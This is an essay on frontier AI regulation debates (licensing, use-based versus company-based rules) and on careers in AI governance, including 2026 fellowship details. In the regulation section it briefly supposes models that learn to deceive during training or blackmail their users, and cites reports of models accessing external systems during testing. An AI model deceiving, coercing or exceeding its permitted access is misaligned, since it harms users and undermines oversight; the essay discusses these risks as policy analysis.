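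Howard's own alternative depends on defenders gaining more from open models than attackers do. That is plausible for software, where a defender with the same model can find and patch the same flaw. It's much less plausible for a new pathogen, since even with good models, people still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Licensing would add to the forces that concentrate AI, but Howard also lists forces that would remain without it, such as Google's huge stores of data and its own chips.

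### Regulating uses, or companies

Howard would regulate the use of AI rather than its development. He argues that the maker of a model is no more responsible for its misuse than the maker of a pen is for a blackmail letter. In his view, a model only turns some numbers into others, so "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", and the harm begins when somebody uses it. He therefore wants governments to regulate high-risk applications, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure that infrastructure, including machines that print DNA.

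Anderljung agreed with part of this. He said that spreading enforcement over many sector regulators would make capture harder, and that courts are even harder to capture. If developers were liable for certain harms, the people who suffered them could sue. He thought liability had a really important role but was not "near enough". He didn't say why, but an obvious reason is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. On sector rules, the paper points out that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

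Howard complains, with some justification, that the paper hardly examines the alternative of use-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against such rules more fully in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie Endowment's proposal for regulating large developers. A model that learns to deceive people probably does so during training, and its users have little chance of detecting it. Putting the duty on users makes no sense if the danger is that a model will blackmail them.

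Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that covered AI decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decided who saw the ad.

Events in 2026 count against Howard's claim that development is harmless. Shah reports several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers accessed external systems during testing. Howard could answer that testing is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is what Anderljung wanted.

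Company-based regulation is a more serious alternative. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply it to any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count a failed run that the company restarts or the computation used to produce artificial training data. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would be worse, because a company could avoid it by not looking for them.

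They also argue that many risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A company may fail to notice an employee who sabotages its security, let a foreign government steal an algorithm, or set hundreds of small models to work together. In this respect, developers are more like banks than drug companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

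Anderljung can accept most of this, because he already wanted to license developers as well as models. He told Rodriguez that a developer's licence seemed "maybe more useful" than approval for each training run. He would lose little by using a company's spending to decide whether it needs a licence. But a spending threshold would miss a small group that makes a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by fine-tuning weights someone else has published.

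### The gap behind the frontier

Rodriguez asked how long the regime could last if compute kept getting cheaper. Anderljung agreed that this was a big challenge. For dangers other than biological weapons and the like, he had some hope that defenders could rely on having stronger models than attackers. He suggested that by the time criminals can freely use GPT-4, GPT-7 might be part of the economy and able to defend against most of what they try.

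Many people are sceptical of using AI to police AI. Anderljung called that a sensible worry but doubted there was much choice. He took some comfort from tax collection, an example of how catching someone can be easier than getting away with it. The tax lawyers at investment banks understand the tax code far better than officials do, he said, yet the officials do "an OK job" of restraining them.

In Anderljung's minefield analogy, society has to disarm the mines before the crowd arrives, so the plan depends on how far behind the crowd is. In 2023 he guessed that the best models anyone could download were "two years-ish" behind the most capable ones. He thought the gap might grow a little, because companies were becoming more hesitant to publish and were investing more in their best systems.

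There were already good reasons to doubt Anderljung's guess that the gap would widen. According to the paper, other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years. Howard, writing the same month, thought the best open models were as good as companies' cheaper, second-tier ones and were improving rapidly. Governments, universities and companies that feared a concentration of power were putting more money into open models. Investment was growing on both sides, so the gap would not necessarily widen.

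A short gap between leading and open models would be a problem for the paper's own timetable. When tests are inconclusive, a developer is supposed to monitor its model for perhaps 12 months before treating it as safe. With a two-year gap, an open model with similar abilities would appear a year after the monitoring ends, but with a six-month gap it would appear halfway through, before anyone knows whether those abilities are dangerous.

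Licences could widen the gap by stopping some developers from publishing their weights. But a developer in a country without licensing could still publish its own. American or European rules could stop businesses from offering that model in those markets, but they couldn't keep the weights off the internet.

Anderljung's reply works best for dangers that better-equipped defenders can deal with quickly. For biological weapons, a short gap would leave very little time, and preparations such as screening DNA orders would have to begin before anyone discovers the danger. The paper also considers an even harder case, in which millions of people could afford to build frontier models. It suggests that governments might then have to put more effort into regulating use and protecting against harm, which would bring Anderljung much closer to Howard's position.

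### Asking for too little

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, made the opposite objection, that the paper asked for too little. He was disappointed because he knew that its main authors were worried about human extinction. He thought they had been half-hearted about licensing and had failed to discuss when a developer should stop a training run. He particularly disliked their example of a company that faces severe penalties only after repeatedly ignoring a regulator's instructions, because fines and public shaming are no use if a single violation might kill everyone.

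Justin Bullock, a co-author, replied that no law achieves perfect compliance, and that the group had been looking for steps that companies, academics and others could agree on. Anderljung accepted more of the criticism. He thought governments would need to approve releases, and ideally the training of particularly risky models, and he favoured "the more intense versions" of what the paper proposed. But he thought it was worth making weaker recommendations to get a broad coalition in favour of regulation. He also thought that loud calls from the industry for strict rules could backfire, because people would suspect its motives.

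He was right about the suspicion, and the coalition faced it anyway. Howard points out early in his essay that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Anderljung's reply is still a reasonable defence of a political compromise. Legislators have since adopted some of the milder measures, such as incident reporting and published risk assessments, whether or not the paper influenced them. His reply is less convincing as an answer to Stein-Perlman. Anderljung believed that governments would need to approve these models in advance, but he and his co-authors wrote that licensing might be excessive for the models of the time, which gave cautious legislators a good reason not to require it.

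## What did he advise people who want to work in AI governance?

The regime Anderljung proposed would need people to write standards, read risk assessments and inspect developers, and in 2023 few people could do that work. When Rodriguez asked in the last eight minutes of the interview whom he would most like to see working on AI governance, his short answer was "lots of people".

He wanted people from economics, public policy and technical subjects, and expected psychology and sociology to become more useful. Many of GovAI's staff had studied philosophy, as he had: his two degrees are in the history and philosophy of science. He valued philosophers more for thinking clearly than for what they had studied. He saw room for mid-career people as well as those starting out. Professors sometimes wrote to ask him how to get into the field, and he hoped more would.

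He was especially keen for young people to work in government. He thought governments would greatly influence how people develop and use AI but often lacked staff who understood it, so a junior person who did understand it could have a large effect quite early in their career.

### Two paths

The first path is policymaking. Anderljung said that people who take it often start with a relevant, prestigious-looking master's degree. During the degree they try to get an internship, perhaps in a US congressional office or at the European Parliament or Commission. They then join a programme that brings new people into government and aim for a useful post in the executive branch. He also suggested helping a political party work out its AI policy.

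The other path, which he called "a little bit more in the thinky direction", is closer to his own work. People on it try to develop new ideas about what good policy would be, usually at a think tank or a university. Many people doing this work in 2023 had been at AI companies. He thought that had been useful but wasn't sure it would last.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), people who finished its fellowship that year still went to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to think tanks and the UK's AI Security Institute. But if governments adopt the waiting periods Anderljung favoured for people moving between companies and regulators, anyone who hopes to work for a regulator will have to think harder before taking a job with a developer.

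People can also combine the two paths. Anderljung did so on secondment to the Cabinet Office, and GovAI still lends some of its researchers to institutions such as Britain's technology department and the OECD.

### The congressional intern

Rodriguez asked whether young people should spend five or ten years building career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that will be useful later, or try to be useful in AI policy as soon as possible. Anderljung said it was hard to give a general answer, but he thought people should pay more attention to what their career capital is for. He would usually advise them to choose work connected to AI policy if they could, and to keep pushing in that direction. This experience would probably help in other jobs too, because so many policymakers had become curious about AI.

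His example was an intern in a congressional office who makes their interest in AI very clear. They might be one of the top two people in the office with anything to say about AI policy, and he thought they would learn a huge amount from that.

This is plausible, because congressional staff have to cover so much. TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and its *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists the offices of this year's 15 fellows. One fellow covers space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education for a single congressman. An office that spreads its staff this thinly could use an intern who knows one subject well. But nine of the 15 have AI among their subjects, and an intern in one of those offices would work beside someone with more experience. Fifteen fellows can't reach most of Congress, so the advice probably still holds in many offices,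 though less often than it did in 2023.

Anderljung told people to build career capital relevant to AI policy, but also to choose a master's degree partly for its prestige. Prestige may well help someone get an interview, but his advice doesn't make clear whether a student should choose a famous general course over a less famous one on technology policy.

### "Go time"

Anderljung said that it felt like "go time" in AI governance. He would gladly have traded an hour from two years earlier for an hour in 2023, because governments and companies had begun to make important decisions and much of the earlier work had been preparation for them. The questions had also become easier, because researchers could take a plan that a government already had and work out what a good version would look like, rather than having to pick something useful from everything a government might do.

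He had been more cautious in an earlier interview about AI policy, where he suggested finding a problem that companies already have, or will have soon, and solving it in a way that also prepares them for more advanced systems. More people will help with such work, including those who doubt that human-level AI will arrive in the next 20 years. By July 2023 he was asking governments directly for rules on the next generation of models. He told Rodriguez that since the release of ChatGPT, people had taken AI more seriously than he had expected.

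The timing argument is a good reason for someone who already has the right skills to move into the field at once. It is a weaker reason for a student to skip training, and he didn't offer it as one. A student who began a two-year master's degree in the autumn of 2023 would have finished in the summer of 2025, with much still to be decided. That was before California's law took effect and well before the White House agreed on outside audits with the AI companies.

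### The programmes he named

Anderljung recommended four ways into government: the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress in the United States, the European Commission's traineeship, and the UK Civil Service Fast Stream. He also described three kinds of post at GovAI. The Commission's traineeship and the Fast Stream are general routes into public service, so a trainee may spend months on work unrelated to AI. His advice about career capital matters most there, because trainees have to seek out AI work themselves. The American and GovAI programmes are more specialised, and all recruited in 2026.

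| Programme | For whom | Length | Recruitment in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Entry-level to senior people, with or without policy experience | 1 to 2 years | Closed for 2027 on 30 August |
| TechCongress, early-career | Technologists with two to six years' experience or a recent graduate degree | 11 months | Closed for 2027; reopens in summer 2027 |
| TechCongress, mid-career | Technologists with at least eight years' experience | 13 months | Closed for 2027; reopens in summer 2027 |
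| GovAI seasonal fellowship | People entering the field at any stage | 3 months | Closed for summer 2027 on 22 November |
| GovAI Research Scholar | People with some knowledge of AI governance | 1 year | Closed |
| GovAI Research Fellow | Experienced researchers | 2 years, renewable | Closed |

Horizon pays people to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks in Washington. Rutgers, which advertised the fellowship to its students, listed the pay as $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience. Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows and has matched nearly all of them with a host organisation, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). That match rate covers only people who won a fellowship, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of winning one.

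Horizon also runs a newer, online Career Accelerator from September to May. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as suiting mid-career people who need money and contacts while changing fields, experienced policy staff turning to AI, and students or professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research. It would suit the professors who were writing to Anderljung in 2023.

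TechCongress is harder to enter straight from university than his account might suggest. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, it turns away people who have just finished a bachelor's degree and have no work experience, and internships don't count. Anderljung's congressional intern would therefore need a graduate degree or two years of full-time work first. Fellows must also move to Washington and be US citizens or qualify for DACA, the scheme for people who came to the country as children.

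Anderljung described TechCongress as a route for technical people, which is still mostly right. Khan (2026), who manages its programmes and outreach, writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it has also taken journalists, geneticists and economists. It has placed nearly 140 people since 2015. About a third stay in government afterwards, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. TechCongress (2025) reported that by June 2025, 30 of its 123 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, the kind of post Anderljung had in mind.

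GovAI has changed more than the others. In 2023 it offered a three-month fellowship each summer and winter for people to work on a research project with a supervisor. It now runs fellowships in London and Washington, and has added an "applied" track for people who want to do something other than research. Fellows on that track in London this winter will receive £12,000 for the three months, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

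The longer posts pay better. A Research Scholar in London typically earns £75,000 to £95,000, and GovAI's *Research Scholar* sets no educational requirements, though the strongest candidates usually have a graduate degree or relevant work experience. GovAI's *Research Fellow* calls for established expertise and a research proposal, and offers £84,000 to £103,500 in London. Applicants for either post take an abstract reasoning test and complete at least one paid work trial before GovAI interviews them.

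### Competition

Anderljung said little about how hard these places are to get. GovAI received 9,700 applications in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. It took 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, according to the main part of its annual report (the director's introduction gives 74). If all the 2025 applications were for the fellowship, there were about 220 for each place.

However, the odds of getting a place may not have worsened. The 81 fellows were a 125% increase on the year before, which implies 36 fellows in 2024 and about 270 applications for each place that year. The number of places grew slightly faster than the number of applications. These ratios are rough, because people often apply in one year to start in the next, and one person may apply several times. Chatbots may account for some of the extra applications, since they make applying quicker. Khan reports that it is noticeable when people use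 them for large parts of their essays.

Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, chose 10 fellows for 2026 from more than 2,200 applications. That is also about 220 for each place, although its fellowship is for reporting and commentary. In *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows*, TechCongress called the round its most competitive so far. It had hoped to recruit 20 fellows for 2026 and placed 15. Khan describes technology policy as hard to break into without policy experience or connections.

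Anderljung was right that the field wanted more people, but a reader could easily have taken this to mean that getting in would be simple. Anyone following his advice now would be wise to apply to several programmes and have a backup plan. One programme he didn't mention is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which lasts three months, pays $18,000 to $24,000 and lets fellows work remotely after the first two weeks.

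About 60% of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, doing temporary work or working in other fields, including AI safety more broadly. It is hard to know how much of this the fellowship caused, because GovAI picks people who already look likely to succeed, and some would have found such jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

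Anderljung had even less evidence in 2023. He was describing what he had seen people do, and GovAI had not yet built its first comprehensive database of its former fellows' careers. He also recommended his own employer's programmes, which was natural because the host had asked whether it was hiring.

His two paths now look too narrow. Both lead to jobs making policy or thinking about it, but GovAI reports an urgent demand for operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who can talk to policymakers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that employers often want research skills together with others, such as management, software engineering or policy. Although job postings don't show whom employers hire, the finding supports Anderljung's preference for specific skills over general prestige.

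80,000 Hours now puts AI governance and policy first in its list of nine AI-focused career paths. The list has separate entries for advocacy, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing people and organisations into the field. Apart from his suggestion about political parties, nothing Anderljung described clearly fits these three entries.

People can also start something new. GovAI is looking for "entrepreneurs-in-residence", who receive a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding to set up an organisation or project. GovAI thinks the field has too few organisations for the important work that needs doing, which is a different shortage from the one Anderljung described in 2023. New organisations might also ease the competition, since they have to hire people.
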